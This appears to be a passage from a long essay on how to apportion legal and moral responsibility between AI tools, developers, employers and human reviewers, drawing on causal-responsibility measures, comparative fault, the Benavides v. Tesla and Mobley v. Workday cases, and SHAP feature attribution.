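D is a statistical distance between two sets of probabilities. If an interviewer ends up with exactly the view that the AI score supports, and their own observations pointed elsewhere, the human share is 0. If the score and their observations support the same view, the human share is 1/2, which is a more sensible way to treat agreement. But a court can't observe an interviewer's probabilities, and the calculation assumes that the interviewer combined the evidence rationally. Douer and Meyer added a separate measure of how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew at the time.

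### Blame and foresight

Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, so all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

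In the hiring example, suppose the AI score is unfavourable and the developer thinks the four possible combinations of interview and reference are equally likely. If both are good, the candidate advances anyway, so the score's degree of responsibility for a rejection is 0. In the two combinations where one is good and the other bad, the degree is 1. If both are bad, it is 1/2. The average is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) / 4, or 5/8.

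A developer who believed that employers used the score only to schedule interviews would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer might ask what the developer *should* have known. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without checking for high blood pressure, although the medical literature warns of the danger. The doctor didn't expect the patient to die, but would have after that ordinary check. The degree of blame can be calculated from what the person believed or from what they should have believed, and someone has to choose which to use.

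Qi and colleagues put this kind of standard at the centre of their 2024 framework for human-AI decisions. They first compare an action with a stated alternative, such as using an AI system with human backup instead of leaving every decision to people. The blameworthiness of using the AI is:

δ = max{0, P(bad outcome with AI) − P(bad outcome without AI)}

If an employer wrongly rejects 8% of good candidates with the AI tool and would have rejected 5% without it, δ is 3 percentage points. If the tool reduces wrong rejections, δ is 0. Qi and colleagues then multiply δ by a discount factor if the AI makes decisions cheaper. This discount might help an employer choose between tools, since some savings are worth a slightly higher error rate, but a wrongly rejected candidate would find it harder to see why the employer's savings should reduce the blame.

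An average can hide individual harm, so Qi and colleagues have separate rules for particular errors. These rules depend partly on whether the AI flagged the case for a person. They tried the rules on 5,863 chest X-rays with labels for pneumonia.

| Type of error | Who answers for it | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| A human-only system would have avoided it | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 73 |
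| A human-only system would also have made it, and the AI flagged the case | The human | 2 |
| A human-only system would also have made it, and the AI didn't flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 83 |

The third row is surprising because asking for help in those 83 cases would have changed nothing, yet Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible. Their reason is that the AI should have recognised that a person might help, which judges its conduct by a standard of good practice. But under the but-for test, a careless failure to ask for help doesn't cause an error that would have happened anyway.

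The test also gives little information about real doctors, because a stronger neural network played the doctor's part. Using the weaker AI with that network as backup lowered the system's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. Agreement with the original grades was only 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues reported the remaining 0.522 as blameworthiness. This calculation treats the human grades as perfectly correct.

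Although the framework is mathematical, it doesn't divide responsibility between the AI and the designer when both are responsible for an error. It also doesn't cover sequences of decisions, which Qi and colleagues left for later research. This gap is serious for hiring, where an early score often affects what an interviewer asks and how a manager interprets the answers.

### Comparative fault

Courts have long divided responsibility without these formulas. Douer and Meyer (2023) contrast two approaches in tort law. Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, claimants recover full damages if they show that the defendant probably caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. Under comparative responsibility, also called comparative fault, a judge or jury divides the damages among the parties by percentage. A claimant who was partly careless can still recover something, and in some places each defendant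 pays only its own share.

When courts divide responsibility, they consider more than each party's contribution to the outcome, although Douer and Meyer describe the percentages as proportional to that contribution. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, courts should consider the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. British courts also consider both causation and blameworthiness.

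Judges who agree about the facts can still divide responsibility very differently. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland stepped out from behind a school minibus and a car hit her. The trial judge put her share of responsibility at 90%, the appeal court reduced it to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50% by three votes to two. The driver's liability rose from 10% of the damages to 50% without any new evidence about the accident.

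### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. The crash happened in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

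According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence lawyer's account from the law firm WSHB, the claimants complained that Autopilot's design let drivers turn it on in unsafe conditions and didn't monitor their attention well enough. Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted that he had been distracted.

In August 2025, the jury put McGee's share at 67% and Tesla's at 33%. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate anyone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggested that Tesla should take the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver might not persuade juries.

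Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and several other groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026.

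Some of these briefs rely on the percentages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation's lawyer, Jay DeSanto, argued that the punitive award had no legal basis and stressed that the jury had found the driver "primarily responsible". But a smaller share doesn't show that Tesla behaved well, because a company could knowingly sell a dangerous product and still have a smaller share than a reckless customer. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant to punishment.

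The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), citing Electrek. The limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, which is too high to reduce the award. The jury's percentages could therefore affect the punitive award even though they were meant to divide compensation.

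### Whether causation comes in degrees

The jury presumably assigned McGee 67% of the responsibility because it thought he had behaved worse. On the claimants' account, the crash required both his inattention and a system that failed to respond to it. Correcting either would have prevented the crash, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and a Shapley calculation would give each a share of 1/2, not 67% and 33%.

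Philosophers disagree about whether such a percentage measures anything. Alex Kaiserman, in *Causal Contribution* (2016), argues that causation itself doesn't come in degrees, but that several causes can contribute to an outcome to different extents, which he measures using probabilities. Carolina Sartorio, in *More of a Cause?* (2020), denies that causal contribution comes in degrees either. She writes about war, where some philosophers think that people who contribute more to an unjust threat are liable to suffer more harm in defence against it.

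Suppose a tank tips over when it holds ten litres, and one person pours in nine and another pours in one. It seems natural to say that the first person contributed more. Someone who doubts degrees of causation can reply that the first person added more water but was no more a cause of the tipping, because the tank would have stayed upright if either person had poured nothing.

The hiring example has the same ambiguity. When a candidate advances with a good AI score and a good reference, the score supplies 40 of the 65 points and the reference supplies 25. If the employer paid a bonus of one dollar per point, the AI score would contribute more to the bonus. But the decision to advance the candidate needed both inputs, and it isn't a quantity that each input adds to. Sartorio's side therefore has a good answer for threshold decisions, though probabilities could still distinguish the inputs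 if some were more likely than others to be favourable.

Sara Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017) that the leading theories of causation don't capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people morally. If she is right, measuring causal contribution more accurately wouldn't necessarily give us a better measure of blame.

Chockler and Halpern's measure works without settling this dispute. Under it, a factor either is a cause or isn't, and its degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have had to change for it to be decisive. The Shapley-Shubik index also avoids the dispute, because it measures power under a voting rule. Both can be useful to an employer or regulator even if Sartorio is right, as long as nobody reads them as percentages of causation.

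Shares of fault can differ from shares of causation. Suppose an AI score and an interview were each decisive in an applicant's rejection. The developer knew that its tool marked down parents, and it hid the problem. The interviewer misheard an answer. Their causal roles are identical, but a jury could reasonably assign most of the fault to the developer. Dividing damages by Shapley value would mean ignoring the concealment. Dividing them by fault can take it into account, but the percentages then depend on a judgement that no causal formula can supply.

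The parties to a lawsuit also don't match the inputs to a decision. If an AI score has a third of the influence, its share has to go to the developer that built the tool, the employer that chose it and set the pass mark, or both. None of the measures determines how to divide that share between them.

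## The case for holding the organisation responsible for the whole decision

A court could avoid most arguments about the AI's share if the organisation that made the decision had to answer for all of it. The employer in the hiring example chose the AI tool, gave it 40 points and set the pass mark at 51. It also picked the interviewer and decided how many candidates the interviewer would see in a day. Supporters of the fifth position think the employer should answer for a wrongful rejection whether the fault lay in the AI score, the interview or the way it combined them.

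Their main argument is that the employer, unlike the candidate, can change any of these things. If the employer has to pay no matter which part fails, it has a reason to find out which part is failing and gains nothing by blaming the most convenient one.

Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions already shift blame in both directions, sometimes saying that the system acted alone and sometimes that a person decided. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its customer service chatbot was separate from the airline and responsible for its own words. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could book first and claim a reduced fare later. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. Companies that sell hiring software tend to make the opposite argument,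 that the employer decides and the software only advises.

"Responsible for the whole decision" has to mean responsible for whatever was *wrongful* about it, since a poor decision can be lawful. An employer can, for example, lawfully turn down a good candidate because the interviewer was tired. Several areas of law define what counts as wrongful, and they differ in how far a claimant can ignore the AI's part.

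### Vicarious liability and disparate impact

An employer's vicarious liability covers wrongs by its employees. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law defines an employee as someone whose manner and means of working the employer controls or has the right to control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that the US Supreme Court relied on agency principles in 1998 to hold employers liable for harassment by supervisors.

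If a recruiter wrongly rejects a candidate, the employer's liability depends little on whether the recruiter followed or ignored the AI score. The AI tool isn't an employee, but the employer can be liable for using it without relying on vicarious liability, because using its own equipment is the employer's own act.

Vicarious liability still requires somebody to have done wrong, and an interviewer who honestly trusts a biased score may not have. Disparate impact law fills part of this gap by making an employer liable for a practice that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended that. A claimant has to identify the specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job.

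Suppose an AI tool passes 60 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men, and the employer later hires 30 people from each group. The final result is balanced, but the tool removed 40 women and only 10 men. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced "bottom line" doesn't excuse a discriminatory step in the selection process.

That decision helps candidates, but it also shows that disparate impact law doesn't usually treat an employment decision as a whole. Title VII lets a claimant challenge the whole process as a single practice only if its elements can't be separated for analysis. The employer in the hiring example records three separate scores, so a candidate would have to say which one produced the disparity. The candidate might be able to challenge the entire process if a manager weighed everything together and wrote nothing down.

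The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing this kind of law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, took its guidance on AI hiring tools off its website in January 2025. That April, an executive order made disparate impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the EEOC had never started its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order didn't change Title VII, and private claimants can still sue.

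### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a software company. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and been rejected every time.

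In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes some of these applications. Mobley was working for Hewlett Packard on contract when he applied for a job there that, he says, required the same qualifications as the one he was doing, and he didn't get it. He applied to another company at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person read his application.

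Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and didn't sue any of the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. Among other problems, the complaint didn't make clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

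His second attempt relied on the discrimination statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. In written questions that May, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) noted that both sides agreed a company is an employer's agent if it carries out a function that employers traditionally carry out themselves. They disagreed about whether Workday did so.

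In July 2024, Judge Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed part of that job to its software. Lin saw nothing in the anti-discrimination statutes that distinguished between delegating a function to software and delegating it to a person reading résumés.

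Not every software company would be an agent under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet, discards everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider has any part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

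Lin also relied on a hypothetical in which a software company secretly builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So if the software company weren't liable as an agent, nobody would be. This is a good argument for holding the developer liable, and it also shows a weakness in the claim that suing the employer is always enough.

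Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination, because he hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Lin also ruled that Workday wasn't an "employment agency", since it screened applicants rather than finding them.

### Workday's reply and the later rulings

Workday says that its customers make the decisions. They can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features, including the AI ones. One AI feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday denied that it recommends applicants or screens them out.

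In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin answered that Mobley's claim was about *participating* in a decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. Even if Workday's software could never reject anyone without an employer's involvement, it might have denied a recommendation to someone with a "low" match.

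The order allowed a provisional group action over age discrimination for people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied an employment recommendation. Workday objected that employers used its features in different ways. Judge Lin replied that whether the system disadvantaged older applicants was a question common to the whole group, however much weight each employer gave the results.

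Lin treated the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, which is very different from testing whether the AI dominated the decision. An applicant who wants the court to stop the practice therefore needn't show that they would otherwise have got the job, but one seeking damages may have to show more. The group action postpones the argument about causation but doesn't settle it.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. Chang describes the group action as combining about that many applications. But the figure is Workday's rough count before the definition's limits are applied, and many people applied more than once.

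In July 2025, Lin extended the group action to AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. By January 2026, the court had authorised notices to people who might join (McCann, 2026, *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature*). In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive).

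In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). The claimants may still be able to show a disparity from applicants' results, but they will have to do the analysis themselves.

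On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday had argued its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities. Lin also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable for how it hires its own staff. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday take the age discrimination question straight to the appeals court.

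None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years. At that stage, a judge can decide claims without a trial.

### Whether an employer controls its vendor's software

The agency theory has a difficulty that the hypothetical about secret screening doesn't resolve. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, but an employer that buys Workday's software can't see its rules, let alone direct them. Lin even reasoned that Workday should be separately liable because its customers weren't alleged to have tight control over it.

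Chang replies that agency law requires only the *right* to control, which a principal can have without using it. An employer can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a particular rejection. Under the Restatement, someone can also be an agent even if the principal can't control their professional judgment, as with a lawyer and a client. Chang calls the situation "functional control inversion" because the employer keeps the formal power while the software does the screening.

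This is plausible for the right to overrule a rejection, but almost any customer can cancel a contract. If that were enough, the employer would also control the maker of the spreadsheet. Workday differs from the spreadsheet's maker because of the job its software does, so Chang's real test is "decisional weight".

Under that test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects candidates before a person sees them. Where software only recommends, Chang says the vendor is an agent if recruiters in practice almost never overrule the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. An AI score worth 40 of 100 points could easily count as one input among several. So a theory that was supposed to avoid measuring the AI's influence requires measuring it to decide whether the vendor is liable at all.

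Chang suggests ways for claimants to start, such as quoting a vendor's advertisements about how much screening time its product saves. Some lawyers have avoided the problem. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026 over software that makes recommendations to recruiters, the claimants relied on consumer-reporting laws instead of agency.

California has adopted a broader rule. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have defined an agent as anyone who exercises a traditional function of the employer on the employer's behalf, including "in whole or in part" through an automated system. The regulators finished their rule after Lin's 2024 order in federal court, and the complaint Chang cites from Mobley's lawyers came later still. The agreement among the three shows that the theory is gaining acceptance, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang thinks, because Chang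 assumes they reached it independently.

### Regulating people and machines as one system

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, make a related argument about rules that apply before a decision goes wrong, whereas liability applies afterwards. They note that more than forty government policies require human oversight of, or involvement with, algorithms, and that many lawmakers assume adding a person will make up for whatever the machine does badly.

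Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of assuming that combining a person and a machine gives you the strengths of both. The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A combined system has problems of its own. For instance, the person may not have time to check the output, or may not know which cases the machine handles poorly. They want lawmakers to regulate the combined system rather than simply require that it include a human.

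To do that, lawmakers would first have to decide what the person is for. *Humans in the Loop* distinguishes nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, justifying the result, protecting the dignity of the person affected, being accountable and slowing things down. These call for different arrangements. An interviewer meant to catch mistakes in the AI score needs to see the score and the evidence behind it, while one meant to give candidates a fair hearing might do better without seeing the score.

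Crootof and colleagues take examples from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where rules cover equipment, operators and organisations together. The three disagree about how good AI is, with Price relatively optimistic and Crootof much less so, and they designed their argument to work either way. Their argument supports the fifth position's view that the whole process should be judged. A regulator could still set separate duties for the developer, the employer and the reviewer, so one company wouldn't have to pay for every failure.

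### Three arrangements and a trade-off

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact way to describe what the person in such a system can do. It models the system as an "oracle machine", with the person as the oracle. The idea comes from computability theory, a branch of mathematics about what computers can calculate. An oracle machine follows its program until it reaches a question the program can't answer, gets the answer from an outside source (the oracle), and then continues.

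A question to the person counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Being able to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Version for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine's result stand, or stop it | A manager approves or blocks the one candidate the AI tool selects |
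| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, which settles the result | A manager chooses from the AI tool's shortlist |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries along the way | A manager and the AI tool go back and forth over the criteria and the candidates |

The points rule in the hiring example doesn't fit neatly into any row. People supply two of the inputs, but they answer a fixed set of questions and the employer then adds up the points. Chiodo and colleagues mention intermediate arrangements like this but leave them aside.

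Chiodo and colleagues think that European law, in practice, accepts endpoint action, where a person steps in only at the end, as meaningful oversight. They would like it to encourage involved interaction, where a person answers many questions during the process. That person learns something about each stage, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But it also becomes harder to say which answer, or which calculation, led to a bad result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it.

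Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong, though the worry is reasonable. The mathematics defines the arrangements but doesn't prove the trade-off, which rests on an informal argument about entangled contributions. Responsibility in the simpler arrangements may also only look clear, because the manager who clicked "approve" is easy to name but may have had no real chance to spot the mistake.

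The trade-off also matters less if the organisation is responsible for every stage. A candidate could then hold the employer liable without knowing which of twenty exchanges between the manager and the AI tool went wrong. The employer would still need to know this to fix the problem, and the fuller record would help. This may be the best argument for the fifth position, because the law could then encourage closer human involvement without making claims harder to win.

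### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

Chiodo and colleagues' main example is a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, partly because Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The software warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

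The operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had asked her to sit with her hands near the wheel for long periods and do nothing, which people do badly. Investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors nonetheless charged the operator and not Uber.

An employer could treat an interviewer in the same way. If it expects each interviewer to assess forty candidates a day and ranks interviewers by speed, it should expect them to stop questioning the AI score. Montgomery describes the reviewer's position as "agency without authority", close enough to the decision to be blamed but too constrained to prevent it. Making the employer liable protects the interviewer from having to compensate the candidate, though it won't stop the employer from disciplining the interviewer afterwards.

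Experiments suggest that people are willing to blame AI systems as well as humans. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants read short descriptions in which a human or an AI system advised on the decision or made it, then judged eight kinds of responsibility. They blamed AI systems and humans to similar degrees for the same task, but assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern duties and authority, such as an obligation to make sure things go well.

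In a more recent study with mock jurors, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if it had missed it too. This is partly reasonable, because the radiologist had a warning. But if the tool raises many false alarms, a careful doctor may have good reason to doubt a warning that turns out to be correct, and could still be blamed for dismissing it.

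These studies measure what people think after reading a short description, whereas a real jury would hear days of evidence. They also offer little guidance on whether the organisation *should* be blamed. But they do suggest that people who rely on intuition won't reliably blame it.

### Dividing the cost between vendor and user

Even if the candidate can recover the full loss from the employer, the employer may want some of it back from the developer. The fifth position doesn't settle how much. Suppose the developer's tool marks down parents, and the employer makes that flaw decisive by setting the pass mark at 61 instead of 51, so that nobody can advance without a favourable AI score.

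Chang would mostly leave the division of liability to contracts. Workday has more than 10,000 business customers and already negotiates indemnities with them, which are promises to cover certain losses of the other side. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades without collapsing, which is a fair answer to the warning that such liability would paralyse the software industry.

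Contracts work less well when one side is much stronger. A small shop that buys a standard hiring package probably can't negotiate the indemnity clause, and it may have to pay for flaws that only the developer could have found. An indemnity is also worthless if the developer is bankrupt. A legislature can instead set a default, as Colorado does by dividing liability for discrimination according to relative fault. But someone then has to compare the developer's conduct with the employer's.

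Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible employer. The employers could then divide the cost among themselves.

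Parliament's solution suits the fifth position better than the judges' solution did, because the injured person doesn't have to pursue every contributor. The employers could divide the compensation by years of exposure, but an AI score and a pass mark have no such common unit, so the developer and the employer would again have to argue about fault or influence.

### Duties that still need a threshold

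Making the organisation liable for everything also doesn't settle when it should mention the AI. A law that requires employers to tell candidates about AI has to define which uses count, or employers would have to disclose spell-checkers and email filters. Lin's spreadsheet example draws a line of this kind. The group action needs another line, between applicants who were denied a recommendation and those who weren't. Lin left the parties to work out whether anything short of a "strong" match counted as a denial.

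The fifth position makes the choice of threshold less important. If an employer is liable for a discriminatory rejection whether or not the AI score crosses some line, it can't avoid liability by keeping the score just below that line. A legislature could then set quite a low threshold for notice, for example by requiring it for any AI output that evaluates a candidate and reaches the person or formula making the decision. That rule would cover a 1-point score as well as the 40-point score.

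Candidates would need that notice even under the broadest liability rule. Mobley suspected software because the rejections came in the middle of the night. If an employer holds its rejections until office hours, applicants have much less reason to suspect software.

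## Whether an AI component's influence can be measured

A predominance threshold, a contribution standard and a division into shares all require working out how much an AI output affected a decision. Computer scientists' best-known methods for measuring influence are feature attribution methods, which give each input of a model a number for its contribution to the model's output. Researchers built most of them to explain what a model did, but these legal tests concern decisions that people also shaped.

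Suppose an AI tool gives a job candidate a low score. Feature attribution might show that a gap in employment lowered the score by 12 points, but it wouldn't show whether the manager read the score, believed it or would have rejected the candidate anyway. A manager could follow or ignore a score whether or not anyone can explain it.

Measuring the AI component's influence requires explaining the whole decision, with the AI score as one input. This is easy under the hiring rule, because its points determine the result for every combination of inputs. If a manager weighs the inputs without a formula, the employer needs a model of the manager's decisions or an experiment.

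### A model of the manager, or an experiment

An employer could fit a statistical model to its past files that predicts the manager's decision from the AI score, the interview rating and the reference, then apply feature attribution to that model. This takes little effort and doesn't disrupt anyone's work, but it measures each input's influence on the fitted model, which may predict the manager's decisions well while relying on different factors than the manager did. For example, the manager may have reacted to something in the interview that nobody wrote down. Scores and ratings also tend to agree, so there may be few cases where they conflict and the employer can see which one the manager follows.

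In an experiment, the employer could run the AI tool on every application but hide the score from the manager in a random half of them. The two halves should otherwise be similar, so a difference in results estimates the effect of showing the score. The employer should compare the halves separately for candidates with favourable scores and those with unfavourable scores. Otherwise the effects could cancel out, and 40% of each half might advance even though the score changed who advanced.

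The employer could also vary the score, giving different managers the same application with a favourable or an unfavourable score. Hiding the score tests what would happen without the AI tool, while varying it tests what would happen if the tool had given a different score. These are the two readings of "without the AI" that gave opposite answers for the candidate with 25 points. Giving real candidates false scores would be unfair, so varying the score suits invented or closed applications, which managers may take less seriously.

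Either experiment measures particular managers using a particular tool. If the developer updates the tool or the managers start to distrust it, the employer would have to repeat the experiment.

### How SHAP treats an absent input

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to the inputs of a model. There is a difficulty, because a player can sit out a game but a model usually needs a value for every input. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain, one must therefore define what it means for an input to be absent. The calculation goes as follows:

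1. Calculate the model's average output over a comparison group.
2. Choose some inputs to count as present, and give them the candidate's real values. Fill in the absent inputs with values from the comparison group and average the output over these replacements.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of present inputs.
4. Add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each one makes.

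Suppose all eight combinations in the hiring example are equally common, so that half of all candidates advance and the average output is 0.5. One candidate has a good AI score, a good interview and a bad reference. Adding the AI score first raises the average to 0.75, adding the interview raises it to 1, and adding the bad reference leaves it there. If the bad reference comes first, the average falls to 0.25. Averaged over all six orders, the AI score and the interview each contribute 1/3 and the reference contributes −1/6. These add up to 0.5, the difference between this candidate's result (1) and the average output.

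SHAP values don't answer the but-for question. The reference has a negative value here, yet a good reference would have left the result unchanged.

A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible subsets of inputs, so software usually samples the subsets or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. Chen and colleagues compared 24 such algorithms.

An input's measured influence depends heavily on the replacement values. The simplest choice is one fixed baseline, such as zero for every input. Chen and colleagues describe two versions of a model that make identical predictions, but one codes men as 0 and the other codes them as 1. With a baseline of zeros, being male gets a value of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second.

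Replacements more commonly come from real data, and there are two main ways to choose them. The conditional method uses only people who match the candidate on the inputs that are present. If weight is present, for example, the method fills in a body mass index that is plausible for that weight. The interventional method, also called the marginal method, draws replacements from the whole comparison group, whether or not they match.

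LIME makes many altered copies of a case and records the output of the model f for each. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to these outputs and uses the weights in g as the attributions. The fit minimises Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² plus a penalty for complexity, where x′ is an altered copy and π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case.

### When the method decides whether the AI predominates

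The choice between the conditional and interventional methods can decide a legal question. Suppose a manager always follows a yes-or-no AI score and never uses the interview rating, which always matches the score. Half of the scores are favourable, and a particular candidate's score and rating are both favourable.

| Inputs present | Average outcome, conditional | Average outcome, interventional |
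|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI score only | 1 | 1 |
| Interview rating only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Resulting attribution** | **AI 0.25, rating 0.25** | **AI 0.5, rating 0** |

Under the conditional method, whichever input comes first raises the average by 0.5, and the other then adds nothing. This is true of the rating as well as the score because a favourable rating and a favourable score always occur together. The interventional method can pair a favourable rating with an unfavourable score, so the rating makes no difference.

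The AI score therefore ties with the interview rating under the conditional method and accounts for all of the measured influence under the interventional method. If a law covered AI only when it outweighed every other factor, an employer's expert could use the conditional method to argue that the law didn't apply, and a candidate's expert could use the interventional method to argue that it did.

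In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a mathematically identical example to argue for the interventional method. They distinguish the average outcome among cases where an input *has* a certain value, E[Y | X = x], from the average outcome if somebody *sets* it to that value, E[Y | do(X = x)], and only the second measures influence. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with interventional ones, so some of the software already used the method Janzing and colleagues favored. They were concerned that other researchers were trying to improve SHAP by making the conditional averages more accurate.

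Janzing and colleagues are right if the question is whether the manager used the rating. The conditional method has other uses, such as finding out whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through inputs that correlate with it. But it can mislead people who read its results as a measure of use. Chen and colleagues mention a model for predicting deaths that didn't use body mass index, yet the conditional method still gave body mass index high importance.

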